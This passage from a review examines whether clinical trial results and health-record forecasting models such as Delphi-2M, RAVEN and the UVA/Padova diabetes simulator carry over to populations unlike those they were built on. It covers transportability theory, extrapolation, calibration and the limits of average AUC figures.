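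Their running example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If only the age mix differs, a square points at age and none points at the outcome, and the formula works with age as the characteristic. In a variation, nobody has recorded age, but both cities have data on language skill, which is correlated with age but does not itself affect the outcome. The two cities differ in language skill. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting, but adjusting for skill will not generally give the right answer, because New Yorkers will tend to be older than Angelenos with the same skill. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error. Data on treatment, outcome and skill are not enough to tell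 which situation holds.

Health records contain many variables like language skill. The number of diagnoses in a patient's record is a rough guide to frailty, but it also depends on how thoroughly the hospital records them. Suppose 80% of patients with five recorded diagnoses are robust at a hospital that records everything, compared with 30% at a hospital that records little. If a treatment helps robust patients by 10 points and frail ones by 4, patients with five recorded diagnoses gain 8.8 points on average at the first hospital and 5.8 at the second. A model trained at the first hospital would therefore overestimate the benefit for patients at the second whose records look identical. This is a realistic risk for Delphi-2M, because its inputs are mostly recorded diagnoses.

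Measurements taken after treatment begins need different handling. If a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol, then cholesterol during treatment is a result of the drug, and entering it in the ordinary formula as if it were age gives a wrong answer. For one such case, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula that uses the relation between the drug and cholesterol in the target population. This problem arises routinely in digital twins that keep taking in new measurements during treatment.

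*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical test that works for any selection diagram. If an effect fails the test, no statistical method can recover it from the available data without further assumptions, however large the dataset. Drawing the diagram is the hard part. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that it requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, which is already controversial in much of medicine, and a credible diagram for a model with more than 1,200 diagnoses would take a great deal of work. No experimental result carries over if every variable has a square, as it should when nothing is known about the new population.

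### When the trial has nobody like the patient

In the stroke drug example, suppose that 30% of the clinic's patients are under 65, 50% are 65 to 80, and 20% are over 80, an age group the trial excluded. The two groups the trial covered contribute 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 points to the clinic's average benefit. The average benefit is 5 + 0.2u, where u is the unknown effect in people over 80.

A treatment cannot change a probability by more than 100 percentage points in either direction, so without further assumptions the clinic's average effect lies between −15 and 25 points. A trial ten times as large, with the same age limit, would leave this range just as wide. Narrowing it requires knowledge from outside the trial. If geriatricians are confident that the effect in people over 80 lies between −5 points (a harm) and 10 points, the clinic's average lies between 4 and 7 points.

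Data on untreated patients also narrow the range of possible effects. If 40% of people over 80 have a stroke within five years under usual care, the drug can lower that rate by at most 40 percentage points and raise it by at most 60. The range for the clinic then shrinks to between −7 and 13 points. A well-calibrated forecast of outcomes under usual care can therefore limit the possible effects of a treatment in a group that never received it, though rarely by enough to choose a treatment.

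A range of 4 to 7 points may be enough for a health service to decide whether to buy the drug, but it doesn't help an 85-year-old, whose own range is still −5 to 10.

Simulations seldom report such ranges. They give a number, and the number for an absent group comes from the model's habits outside its data. Consider three models that reproduce the stroke trial perfectly:

| How the model treats people over 80 | Their effect (points) | Clinic average (points) |
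|---|---|---|
| Same effect as the nearest group | 4 | 5.8 |
| Continues the fall of 6 points per age group | −2 | 4.6 |
| Falls back on the trial average | 8.8 | 6.8 |

No trial data could favour one of these models over another, yet they give different answers about whether the drug helps or harms an 85-year-old. Running each model many times would only produce a narrow spread around its own answer. Modern neural networks behave in less obvious ways outside their data, but they also rely on some assumption of smoothness there, and a confident output depends on that assumption.

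Zou and colleagues use an explicit rule for extending a trend beyond the data. Models built from decision trees don't do this on their own, so the team added a curve that becomes a straight line at its ends and depends on each person's estimated chance of having joined the trial. They applied the method to a trial of depression care after heart attacks and related emergencies, using records from All of Us, a large and diverse American research cohort. They estimated a larger benefit for the wider population than the trial had found. In simulated data, their method did better than its competitors when the populations differed a lot. Nobody knows whether the straight line is right for the real patients, but because it is a separate part of the model, other researchers can replace it and see how much the answer changes.

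### Measuring how much an estimate extrapolates

*Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (Arbour, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to do this. Predictions from many methods, including linear regression, are weighted sums of the outcomes in the training data, and some weights can be negative. Suppose researchers know a drug's benefit at ages 50 and 70 and draw a straight line through the two points to predict the benefit at 80. The prediction equals 1.5 times the benefit at 70 minus 0.5 times the benefit at 50. No mixture of 50- and 70-year-olds has an average age of 80, and the negative weight shows that the prediction extrapolates beyond the data.

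Their method penalizes negative weights, and the analyst increases the penalty step by step. With no penalty, it behaves like ordinary regression and relies fully on the assumed shape of the relation. With a very large penalty, all the weights are positive, so the estimate is an average over real participants who may not resemble the target patients. Their error bound has one part for that mismatch, one for a wrong assumption about shape and one for random noise. In artificial data with a curved relation, a little extrapolation reduced the error and a lot increased it.

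The team tried this on START, a trial that randomised 1,271 people with opioid addiction to buprenorphine or methadone. Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines made up a smaller share of the trial than of people entering publicly funded treatment across most of the United States. With no penalty, the estimated difference in relapse between the drugs for these women matched that from a linear regression. As the penalty grew, the estimate moved towards zero, and under some settings it changed from favouring methadone to favouring buprenorphine. The original estimate came largely from assuming a straight-line relation, so its move towards zero does not mean the two drugs are equally good for these women. Arbour and colleagues advise caution in using the original estimate and better recruitment in future trials.

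A simulation's developers could run a similar check by varying how the model extrapolates and reporting which patients' predictions change. The method applies directly only to models that work as weighted sums. It also assumes that the two populations have no unmeasured differences. If they do, a prediction could be wrong even if it stays stable.

### Borrowing from health records

Patients missing from trials often do appear in health records, where some of them have received the treatment. Their outcomes are biased by the way doctors choose whom to treat, but the bias may be regular enough to correct. Li (2026), in *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes*, proposes the following steps:

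1. In the large observational dataset, estimate the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people of each kind.
2. In the small trial, fit a line that predicts the true effect from that difference.
3. Apply the line to everyone in the observational dataset and average the results.

In the stroke example, suppose the records suggest benefits of 12 points for people under 65, 4 points from 65 to 80 and none over 80. The trial found benefits of 10 and 4 points for the two younger groups. The line that fits both trial results is 0.75 times the figure from the records, plus 1 point. It gives a benefit of 1 point for people over 80 and 5.2 points for the clinic as a whole.

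Li's own example is a study of how much rotating maize with soybeans raises maize yields in the American Midwest. The researchers had field experiments at 11 locations, none of them in Indiana or Michigan, and satellite estimates of yields for the whole region. They used the experiments to correct the satellite estimates, and the corrected estimates covered Indiana and Michigan.

Unlike the transport formula, the procedure gives a well-defined answer even without overlap. That answer is the average effect in the target population if exchangeability holds and the relation between the biased figures and the true effects has the assumed form everywhere. Otherwise, the estimate for absent groups may be far from their real effect.

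The method is harder to apply to medicine than to maize. Doctors might give the stroke drug only to the fittest patients over 80, who would have done well anyway, while giving it to almost everyone under 65. The records would then overstate the drug's benefit more in the oldest group than in the others, and a correction learned from younger patients would leave most of that extra bias in place. The method also needs some treated and some untreated patients of every kind, so it would not work for the hospital in Feng and colleagues' example, where everyone above a certain creatinine level receives dialysis.

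### Relative and absolute effects

The examples so far describe effects in percentage points, but doctors often describe them as ratios. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke prevents 10 strokes per 100 patients whose risk is 20% and 2 per 100 whose risk is 4%. Unless a drug does nothing, its effect in two populations with different risks can be the same as a ratio or in percentage points, but not both.

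Several studies have compared the two and found that ratios vary less between patients at high and low risk. That makes a common shortcut attractive: take the ratio from trials and the risk from the target population. Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, did this for hormone-blocking treatment of breast cancer. Twenty trials with 21,457 patients had given a hazard ratio of 0.68 for death from breast cancer, meaning that at any moment treated women were dying at about two thirds the rate of untreated women. The team combined this figure with death rates among 22,726 treated women in England, all aged 20 to 50 at diagnosis. The number of lymph nodes containing cancer made a large difference to the result:

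| Lymph nodes with cancer | 15-year risk of breast cancer death with treatment | Estimated reduction due to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 3.8 points |
| 1 to 3 | 21.9% | 8.4 points |
| 4 to 9 | 39.1% | 12.4 points |
| 10 or more | 60.1% | 13.8 points |

The estimated benefit was also larger for Black women (9.7 points) than for white women (7.1 points). The difference came entirely from Black women's higher death rate, because the calculation used the same hazard ratio for everyone. A simulation trained on healthy volunteers could estimate the hazard ratio correctly and still understate treatment's benefit to a high-risk patient because it underestimated her starting risk.

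Ratios don't always carry over, either. Shook-Sa and colleagues cite a recent study that found relative effects often fail to transfer between populations with different risks. Hazard ratios have a further problem, even when the treatment cuts every patient's death rate by the same proportion. The frailest patients die first, and they die faster without treatment, so the untreated survivors gradually become healthier as a group than the treated survivors. This pulls the overall ratio towards 1, by an amount that depends on the mix of frail and robust patients. In the team's simulated data, where the drug's relative effect was identical for everyone, applying the hazard ratio to a different mix gave an average error of 0.5% when risk factors were moderate and 12.2% when they were strong. Risk ratios, which compare the share of patients who have died by a given date, do not have this problem.

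Carrying over either kind of effect requires a weaker assumption than carrying over the outcomes themselves. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two psoriasis trials, one comparing etanercept with ustekinumab and the other comparing ustekinumab with a placebo. To compare etanercept with a placebo, researchers could take one arm from each trial, which is valid only if similar patients in the two trials would have similar outcomes. Or they could compare each treatment with ustekinumab, which both trials included, and assume only that differences between treatments carry over.

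Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients improve on etanercept and 70% on ustekinumab in the first trial, while 65% improve on ustekinumab and 5% on the placebo in the second. Comparing the etanercept arm directly with the placebo arm gives etanercept an advantage of 55 points. Comparing each with ustekinumab in its own trial gives −10 + 60, or 50 points. The results differ by 5 points because patients in the first trial did better on ustekinumab, for whatever reason, and the second method removes that difference.

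Like the single borrowed arm, simulated control patients allow a valid comparison only if their outcomes are accurate in absolute terms, so any calibration error becomes an error in the estimated effect.

### An error bound from machine learning

Computer scientists came to the same problem from prediction. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how many mistakes a yes-or-no classifier can make in a population it was not trained on. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, their answer is

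target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong in the population it came from. The divergence d measures how far the two populations differ in ways that affect classifiers of the chosen type. Researchers can estimate d without outcomes from the target population, by training a second classifier to tell source patients from target patients. If this second classifier can barely tell them apart, d is small.

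The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the two populations. It is large when no such classifier works well on both. Developers need outcomes from the target population to estimate it, and they lack these when they apply a model to an unseen population.

Suppose two populations have identical characteristics, but the outcome that follows from those characteristics is reversed for 20% of patients in the second. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first population will be wrong about 20% of patients in the second. Source error and d are both zero, so λ accounts for the whole error, which comes purely from concept shift.

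Ben-David and colleagues expect the disagreement between populations to be small in practice. That seems right for spam filters, one of their examples, since people mostly agree about which emails are spam. The assumption is less safe for medical records, because patients with identical inputs can differ in risk. For example, the Bangladeshi woman in London may have a different risk from women with the same inputs in Delphi-2M's training data.

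The bound is a worst case and often far too pessimistic to forecast accuracy. It also measures error by counting wrong answers, whereas a simulation's main output is a risk. But it shows a trade-off in choosing a model. Restricting the type of model tends to reduce d, because fewer differences between the populations can affect it, but tends to increase λ, because a restricted model may fit neither population well. A mechanistic simulator is restricted in this sense because its equations rule out most of the patterns a neural network could learn.

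### Do equations of physiology extrapolate?

The history of the UVA/Padova simulator gives some support to the claim that mechanistic models work for patients their builders never studied. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis on the simulator, its glucose model was fitted to data from 204 healthy people. *CarbMetSim*, which describes a rival simulator, also lists 14 people with type 2 diabetes. None of these people had type 1 diabetes, yet the equations became the core of the type 1 simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008. Extending the model to type 1 diabetes was plausible because the disease removes one identifiable part of the system, the pancreas's supply of insulin, which the modellers could replace with injected insulin.

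But *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, the dangerously low glucose that insulin treatment can cause. This is a serious error in a tool meant to test automated insulin delivery. The 2013 revision made insulin act differently below a certain glucose level and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far. Healthy people rarely reach such low levels after a meal, so the original data probably contained little about what happens at those levels. Testing on more virtual patients would not have exposed the error, because all 300 shared the same equations. The 2017 version added the daily rhythm in insulin sensitivity, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

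The simulator's supporters have generally been careful about this. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, stresses that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and discard poor designs. Discarding poor designs is much easier than predicting how a treatment will work in a new population.

*The Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, 2022) goes further, presenting the related type 2 simulator as a way to experiment safely on virtual people with severe and possibly rare conditions. But the accuracy of those experiments depends on where the simulator's parameters came from. *Tailoring the Padova Type 2 Diabetes Simulator for Treatment Guidance* reports that they came from 204 healthy people and 51 with early-stage type 2 diabetes. It calls the resulting simulator unsuitable for testing treatments in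 people with advanced, insulin-dependent disease or in other age or ethnic groups. Ideally, researchers would repeat the underlying experiments in each of those groups, but the experiments require several chemical tracers and are expensive, slow and hard on patients.

Generating more virtual people does not solve this problem. Ganji, El Fathi and colleagues (2024) propose a statistical method for selecting a subset of the 6,062 virtual subjects in a newer type 2 diabetes simulator so that the subset reproduces the results of a clinical trial. The method can correct the mix of patients if the right kinds are already in the pool. But it requires trial results from the population of interest, so it cannot show in advance how an untested population would respond.

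Selection diagrams help show which parts of the extrapolation claim are sound. A modeller might put a square on insulin sensitivity to show that it varies between populations, and none on the equation linking insulin, sensitivity and glucose. If that is correct, researchers need only measure sensitivity in the new population, and the equation carries over. But they still need patient data to estimate the parameters. Patients with kidney disease, for example, clear insulin more slowly, so a simulator that adjusted only their insulin sensitivity would get their glucose wrong even if its equations were perfect.

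One advantage of mechanistic models over neural networks is that outsiders can inspect their assumptions. A specialist who read the 2008 equations could notice that glucagon was missing and predict that the model would perform poorly at low glucose. Nobody can identify Delphi-2M's assumptions about people over 80 by reading its weights.

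## Forecasts tested on populations outside the training data

Researchers can use theory to identify the assumptions behind a prediction, but they need data to check whether those assumptions hold in a new population. In external validation, they run a finished model on people from another place and compare its predictions with what happened to them. Developers have now done this for several generative event models, mostly summarising the result as an average AUC.

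### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on UK Biobank and ran it unchanged on the records of 1.93 million people, everyone aged 50 to 80 who was living in Denmark on 1 January 2016. The model used each person's diagnoses up to that date to compute a yearly rate for every disease. The researchers skipped 2016 and compared the rates with the diagnoses of 2017. Skipping a year makes the test harder and more useful, because many diagnoses come within weeks of an earlier one, while doctors are still working out what is wrong.

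Delphi-2M's average AUC over 796 diseases was 0.67 in the Danish data, compared with 0.69 in a matching test on later UK Biobank data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model kept about nine tenths of its advantage over guessing (0.17 out of 0.19). It tended to predict the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores.

The Danish result is in some respects better than it looks. The Danish data had nothing on weight, smoking or drinking, and the diagnoses came from a hospital register, while UK Biobank also draws on general practices and participants' own reports. These missing inputs probably explain some of the small loss. The British test used for comparison was also fairly easy, since most people in it had contributed their earlier records to the training data.

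Still, 0.67 is a modest score. It means that about one pair of people in three was ranked in the wrong order. The scores also varied between diseases, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If they follow a bell curve, about one disease in six scored below 0.58.

In UK Biobank, Delphi-2M did about as well as the risk scores doctors already use for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The comparison is a bit unfair because doctors use that test to diagnose diabetes. Still, it suggests that anyone forecasting diabetes in an unfamiliar population should measure blood sugar first, because a blood test depends much less on how thoroughly local doctors keep records than a list of past diagnoses does.

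The Danish test covered one-year rates, but Delphi-2M's main selling point is simulating whole futures. Shmatko and colleagues tested those simulations in UK Biobank by simulating the health of about 63,600 people from age 60. In the first simulated year, 17% of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, the figure was below 14%, so most of the advantage had gone. Overall disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were about right, which is useful for planning health services but doesn't help much with one patient. The article reports no such test for Denmark, where errors in the rates would build up from one simulated event to the next.

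Calibration is a bigger gap in the evidence. In UK Biobank, the predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases in each five-year age band. Shmatko and colleagues describe a method for making a similar comparison in the later British data and in Denmark, by sorting people into ten groups according to predicted rate, but the main article gives no Danish result. Such a result would be useful because the Danish registers cover everybody, including people who would have ignored an invitation to join UK Biobank. It could show whether training on healthy volunteers makes the predictions too low, which the AUC can't show.

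The Danish data test whether Delphi-2M's forecasts carry over from volunteers to a whole population, and from one country's medical records to another's. But Denmark, like Britain, is rich, has a largely European population and provides public health care. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain also describes both datasets as biased in age and ethnicity. A much harder test would be a country where many people with diabetes or high blood pressure are never diagnosed. Delphi-2M would give those people the low risks of healthy Britons, because it relies only on their recorded diagnoses.

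### The bias audit

Shmatko and colleagues also looked for signs that Delphi-2M had learned how UK Biobank was assembled as well as how disease develops. The clearest sign concerned deaths, since participants had to be alive to join. The data therefore contain no earlier deaths and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly, such as some cancers.

This created a second problem, because deaths begin to appear in the data at the age of joining, which is also when the cohort recorded each participant's weight, smoking and drinking. A model could easily learn to associate the recording itself with a higher risk of death. To prevent this, the developers moved these entries to random dates between 20 years before joining and 40 years after. They acknowledge that this probably makes the model understate the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight. If so, Delphi-2M would tend to underestimate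 disease in a population that smokes more than UK Biobank's volunteers do.

The model does not reliably cover ages above 80, so the developers cut off the simulated futures at that age. A user who removed the cut-off would still get simulated futures for 90-year-olds.

Gaps in UK Biobank's hospital records can greatly affect predictions of septicaemia, a life-threatening blood infection. Hospital records supply 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicts a rate eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people with none. The Danish register has almost no such gaps. A model that learned from the British gaps could therefore predict the wrong rates in Denmark and still rank people fairly well by risk, because Danes who have been in hospital really are at higher risk than those who haven't.

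The audit's findings on ethnicity and deprivation are somewhat more encouraging. In UK Biobank, white participants had lower recorded rates of disease than others, and rates rose with deprivation. Delphi-2M reproduced both patterns although it takes neither ethnicity nor deprivation as an input. The patterns must have come from people's earlier diagnoses and habits, so the inputs capture some of the difference in risk between groups. This is some reason to trust the model's forecast for the Bangladeshi woman in London. But the audit compared the forecasts with data from other UK Biobank participants, who were mostly healthier than the people around them, and reproducing the direction of a difference is easier than getting its size right.

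Shmatko and colleagues also tested whether the model ranked people equally well in each group. For every disease, they calculated an AUC for each of five ethnic groups and for different levels of deprivation. They flagged groups whose AUC differed from the average by more than chance would explain, and they list the diseases concerned in a supplementary table. The method is sensible but has little power for small groups, and they included groups with as few as 12 cases of a disease. With 12 cases, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08. Because the team made so many comparisons, they flagged only gaps of about four standard errors or more, so a group could go unflagged even if the model did no better than guessing for it.

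The groups were also broad. "Asian or Asian British" combines Bangladeshi participants with Indian and Pakistani ones. A fifth of the cohort was set aside for this kind of testing. A random fifth would include about 47 of the 236 Bangladeshi participants, too few to learn much about more than a thousand diseases.

### Transfers between hospitals

Other developers have moved models between health systems whose records differ more than those of Britain and Denmark. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, a model trained on the records of about 900,000 patients of a New York health system to predict the full set of events at a patient's next visit. The researchers then applied RAVEN, without retraining, to records from Stanford to predict first diagnoses of six conditions in the year after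 a hospital stay. The two systems code many things differently, and RAVEN could use only 25% of the rows in the Stanford data.

RAVEN was compared with four kinds of model trained at Stanford itself. When these had the full local training data, the best of them beat RAVEN on all six diagnoses. The gap was small for hypertension (an AUROC of 0.718 against 0.705) but large for pancreatic cancer (0.885 against 0.786). RAVEN beat all four local models on hypertension and lupus when they were trained on little data, at most 128 patients with the diagnosis and 128 without it.

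These figures slightly overstate RAVEN's performance, because Gao and colleagues tried three versions and the best one differed by disease. A hospital with no outcome data of its own couldn't know which to pick. The results for lupus and coeliac disease also rest on only 20 and 21 cases. Even so, RAVEN still ranked patients usefully without three quarters of its input, so it has learned something that holds on both coasts.

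RAVEN's scores are not probabilities, though. Even in New York, using them as risks was worse than giving every patient the average risk. In more than half of the cases, the predicted risk fell at some point as the forecast period got longer. A true risk cannot fall this way, because anyone who falls ill within two years has also fallen ill within three. A simple correction fitted to other New York patients removed over 90% of the average calibration error. Gao and colleagues conclude that a hospital elsewhere would need to recalibrate the scores on its own patients before using them as risks.

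RAVEN makes its prediction in a single step, while the models it was compared with simulate 64 futures per patient. On New York patients, the simulating models had average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.66 for diseases starting within two years, and RAVEN scored 0.78. Simulating more futures didn't close the gap. Simulating a patient's future event by event is flexible, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate way to forecast, even for patients like those in the training data.

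Losses can be much larger in intensive care. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on three outside datasets. Its average AUROC was only about 0.65 without retraining, and further training on patients from the new datasets raised it by 0.20 to 0.25. The outcomes were evidently predictable in the new hospitals, so most of the loss came from differences in patients, treatment and record-keeping. For instance, the frequency of measurements varies a lot between units.

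One response is to train on data from many hospitals. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* presents ICareFM, whose developers pooled and harmonised intensive care data on a very large scale because existing models need extensive adaptation in each new setting. Pooling should help with differences in record-keeping, since the training data includes many styles of it. It would help less with kinds of patients who are rare in all the contributing hospitals.

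### Transfers in cancer

Forecasts based on blood tests might transfer to new populations better than forecasts based on diagnostic codes. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) or ovarian cancer. The model uses 39 routine blood measurements taken over time to predict which of 162 complications a patient will develop within two years. The researchers tested it unchanged on MIMIC-IV and on CoMMpass, an American myeloma registry. The table gives the AUROCs for several groups of complications.

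| Complication | Munich | MIMIC-IV | CoMMpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.67 | not recorded |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Predictions for diabetes and kidney disease, which have their own blood markers (glucose and filtration rate), transferred well from Munich to Boston, but predictions for infections did not. Fungal infections had the highest AUROC in Munich and one close to chance in Boston, so a high score in Munich didn't reliably indicate a high score in Boston. Part of the reason is that German and American hospitals follow different rules on when to record an infection as a secondary diagnosis and are paid differently for doing so. Lübberstedt and colleagues point out that their data can't separate these coding differences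 from real differences between the patients.

They also found that testing a model only on the population it was trained on can be misleading about which inputs it needs. Retraining the model without age or without sex changed its average AUROC in Munich by only 0.004, but lowered it by 0.024 and 0.029, respectively, for the American patients in CoMMpass. CoMMpass lacks estimates of kidney filtration, which are calculated partly from age, so the model could no longer infer a patient's age from them.

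In *TwinWeaver*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on ordinary care records of American patients with 20 types of cancer, from a database of 93,054 people. They tested it on two lung cancer trials sponsored by Roche, where several of them work. They measured discrimination with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but accounts for when events happen. Without further training, the model averaged 0.656 for survival and disease progression. A conventional statistical model trained on two other trials scored 0.648, and the language model scored 0.672 after further training on those trials. The differences are small, and the team did no significance tests because the trials had too few patients.

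This transfer was fairly favourable because trials admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary clinics do, so most trial participants probably had close counterparts among the tens of thousands of patients in the records. Going from trials to ordinary clinics, or from volunteers to the public, means predicting for people who have no such counterparts. Even within its own database, the model scored 0.502, no better than chance, when predicting the spread of cancer to other organs, probably because few of the 20 cancer types had data on that spread.

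CoMET, the model described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, is by far the largest of these models and has had no comparable outside test. The software company Epic and its partners trained it on 118 million patients from a database of records from 310 health systems, then tested it on other patients from the same database. Across 78 tasks, it mostly matched or beat models built for each task. For example, its AUROC for hospital readmission within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model.

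With so many patients, few kinds of American patient can be completely absent from the training data. However, the developers trained and tested the model only on patients whose records showed a minimum amount of contact with the health system. This is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking gaps in the records for good health, but it excludes people who rarely see a doctor, and we can't tell from the test results how well the model would work for them. The developers also acknowledge that they measured only overall performance, not accuracy or calibration in particular groups.

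### The antipsychotic trials and what followed

*T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018) described an experiment using five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs, which had 1,511 patients in total and recorded the same 125 characteristics before treatment. The aim was to measure how well a model's predictions of who would improve within four weeks held up under different kinds of testing, including on patients from other trials. Chekroud and colleagues published a similar study in *Science* in 2024, in which models that predicted well within the trial they were trained on failed in the other trials. The team suggested that the trials might be too different from one another.

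Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed a more ordinary explanation. The 2024 models used up to 217 characteristics but learned from only 1,032 to 1,414 patients. With so many inputs and so few patients, a model will find coincidental patterns that don't recur in any other group of patients.

To test whether useless inputs alone could produce failures like those of 2024, researchers pooled 18 trials of two related drugs. They drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so differences between trials couldn't explain a failure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. One type of model scored 0.61 with 33 sensible inputs and 0.53 after they added 104 columns of random numbers. Another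 type fell from 0.58 to 0.54 with 184 random columns. The useless inputs were enough to produce similar failures.

Hieronymus and colleagues then trained a combined model on up to 4,384 patients and tested it on three trials outside its training data. It scored 0.68 on these, compared with 0.63 on held-out patients from the original pool. Prediction across trials is therefore possible here, but still too weak to base a treatment on. The new trials were also not very different from those in the pool. They tested the same drugs, and although two of them recruited adolescents, so did two of the 18 trials in the pool.

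*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports a test with a bigger difference between the two groups of patients, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 63.5% to 65.7%, compared with 62.4% to 69% in their own group.

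The 2024 result is therefore weaker evidence against transfer than it first seemed. It is still good evidence that a model's accuracy within its original data is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. A model may also fail in a new population because it never learned a real pattern from the original data, rather than because the new population is different.

### What an average AUC hides

Every model above with an outside test has at least one respectable figure from it, but these figures are nearly all measures of ranking. The calibration results and the breakdowns by patient group in the main papers come from the population that supplied the training data:

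| Model | Outside test | Calibration results from | Results by group from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | Denmark | UK Biobank | UK Biobank (ethnicity, deprivation) |
| RAVEN | Stanford | New York | New York (age, sex) |
| Munich cancer model | MIMIC-IV, CoMMpass | Munich | Munich (age, sex, type of cancer) |
| TwinWeaver's model | Two lung cancer trials | none; developers say survival curves need work | Training database (type of cancer) |
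| CoMET | none | Training database (number of visits) | none |

An AUROC can be high for reasons that don't help any patient. RAVEN's AUROC for prostate cancer in New York was 0.910, but half of a typical population are women, who can't get the disease. A model given only each person's sex would rank every man with prostate cancer above all the women and order the men at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on only the people for whom each prediction made sense. For heart failure, leaving out everyone under 45 lowered the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.810. To avoid the same problem, Shmatko and colleagues compared only people of the same sex and similar age in their main UK Biobank results.

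The Munich model's average AUROC was 0.721 for women and 0.678 for men, but 0.740 for everyone together. The overall figure is higher than both because it also includes comparisons between women and men. Some of those are easy because all the ovarian cancer patients were women, and their complications differ from those of myeloma. For metastatic disease, the AUROC was 0.64 in ovarian cancer, 0.61 in myeloma and 0.73 overall. Much of the model's apparent skill came from telling the two cancers apart, which a patient's doctor can already do.

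An overall AUC also contains almost no information about small groups. It is an average over pairs of one person who got the disease and one who didn't. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and has the same disease rate as everyone else, both people belong to it in only one in 400 pairs (0.05 × 0.05). If the model ranked these pairs at random but got 75% of the others right, they would lower the overall AUC by less than 0.001.

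Some of a model's apparent skill may also come from doctors' own judgment. CoMET often flagged patients as likely to have a particular liver or joint disease weeks before the diagnosis, but its developers note that it may have been responding to tests doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease. A model that relies on such tests would do worse for patients whose doctors order fewer of them, and these are often the patients who most need an early warning.

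Forecasts with a correctly measured AUC above 0.8 can still be less useful than that figure suggests. In New York, 1.1% of RAVEN's two-year predictions for heart failure were followed by the disease, and the 5% with the highest scores included 37% of these cases. A clinic that followed up the top 5% of 10,000 predictions would check 500, find about 41 cases, and miss another 69. That may be worth doing if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but the scores would be a poor basis for prescribing a drug with serious side effects.

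Publishing the AUC for each group would help, but it can mislead because the AUC depends on how much risk varies within the group. Imagine two groups in which half the people have a 5% risk of a disease. The other half have a 10% risk in the first group and a 40% risk in the second. A model that predicted everyone's risk exactly would have an AUC of 0.59 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. The second group has three times as much disease, yet the model seems to work much better for it because its high-risk members are easier to pick out. Poor care can produce this pattern if illnesses that go untreated for years leave some people far sicker than others.

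If the model had learned from healthier people and halved every predicted risk in the second group, the AUC there would still be 0.75. But if treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 25% or higher, nobody in the group would get it.

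## Simulated treatments compared with randomised trials

Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens to the patient. A treatment simulation is harder to check because it compares the patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, and only one of those can be observed. If a model predicts that a statin will lower a woman's cholesterol by 30% and she takes the statin, nobody learns what her cholesterol would have been without it.

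Randomised trials get around this by comparing groups. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment must be the cause. *Causal inference and digital twins*, a review that also covers simulated control arms, calls randomised control groups the gold standard for this reason. But a trial measures the average effect, which is the same for a drug that lowers stroke risk by 10 percentage points in half of the patients and does nothing for the rest as for one that lowers it by 5 points in everyone. If the first drug were simulated as if it were the second, the simulation could match the trial and still be wrong about every patient.

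To imitate a trial, researchers start with patients who resemble its participants and run the model twice for each, once with the treatment written into the patient's record and once without. The simulated effect is the average difference in outcomes between the two sets of runs, which they compare with the trial's published effect.

### HealthFormer outside its own cohort

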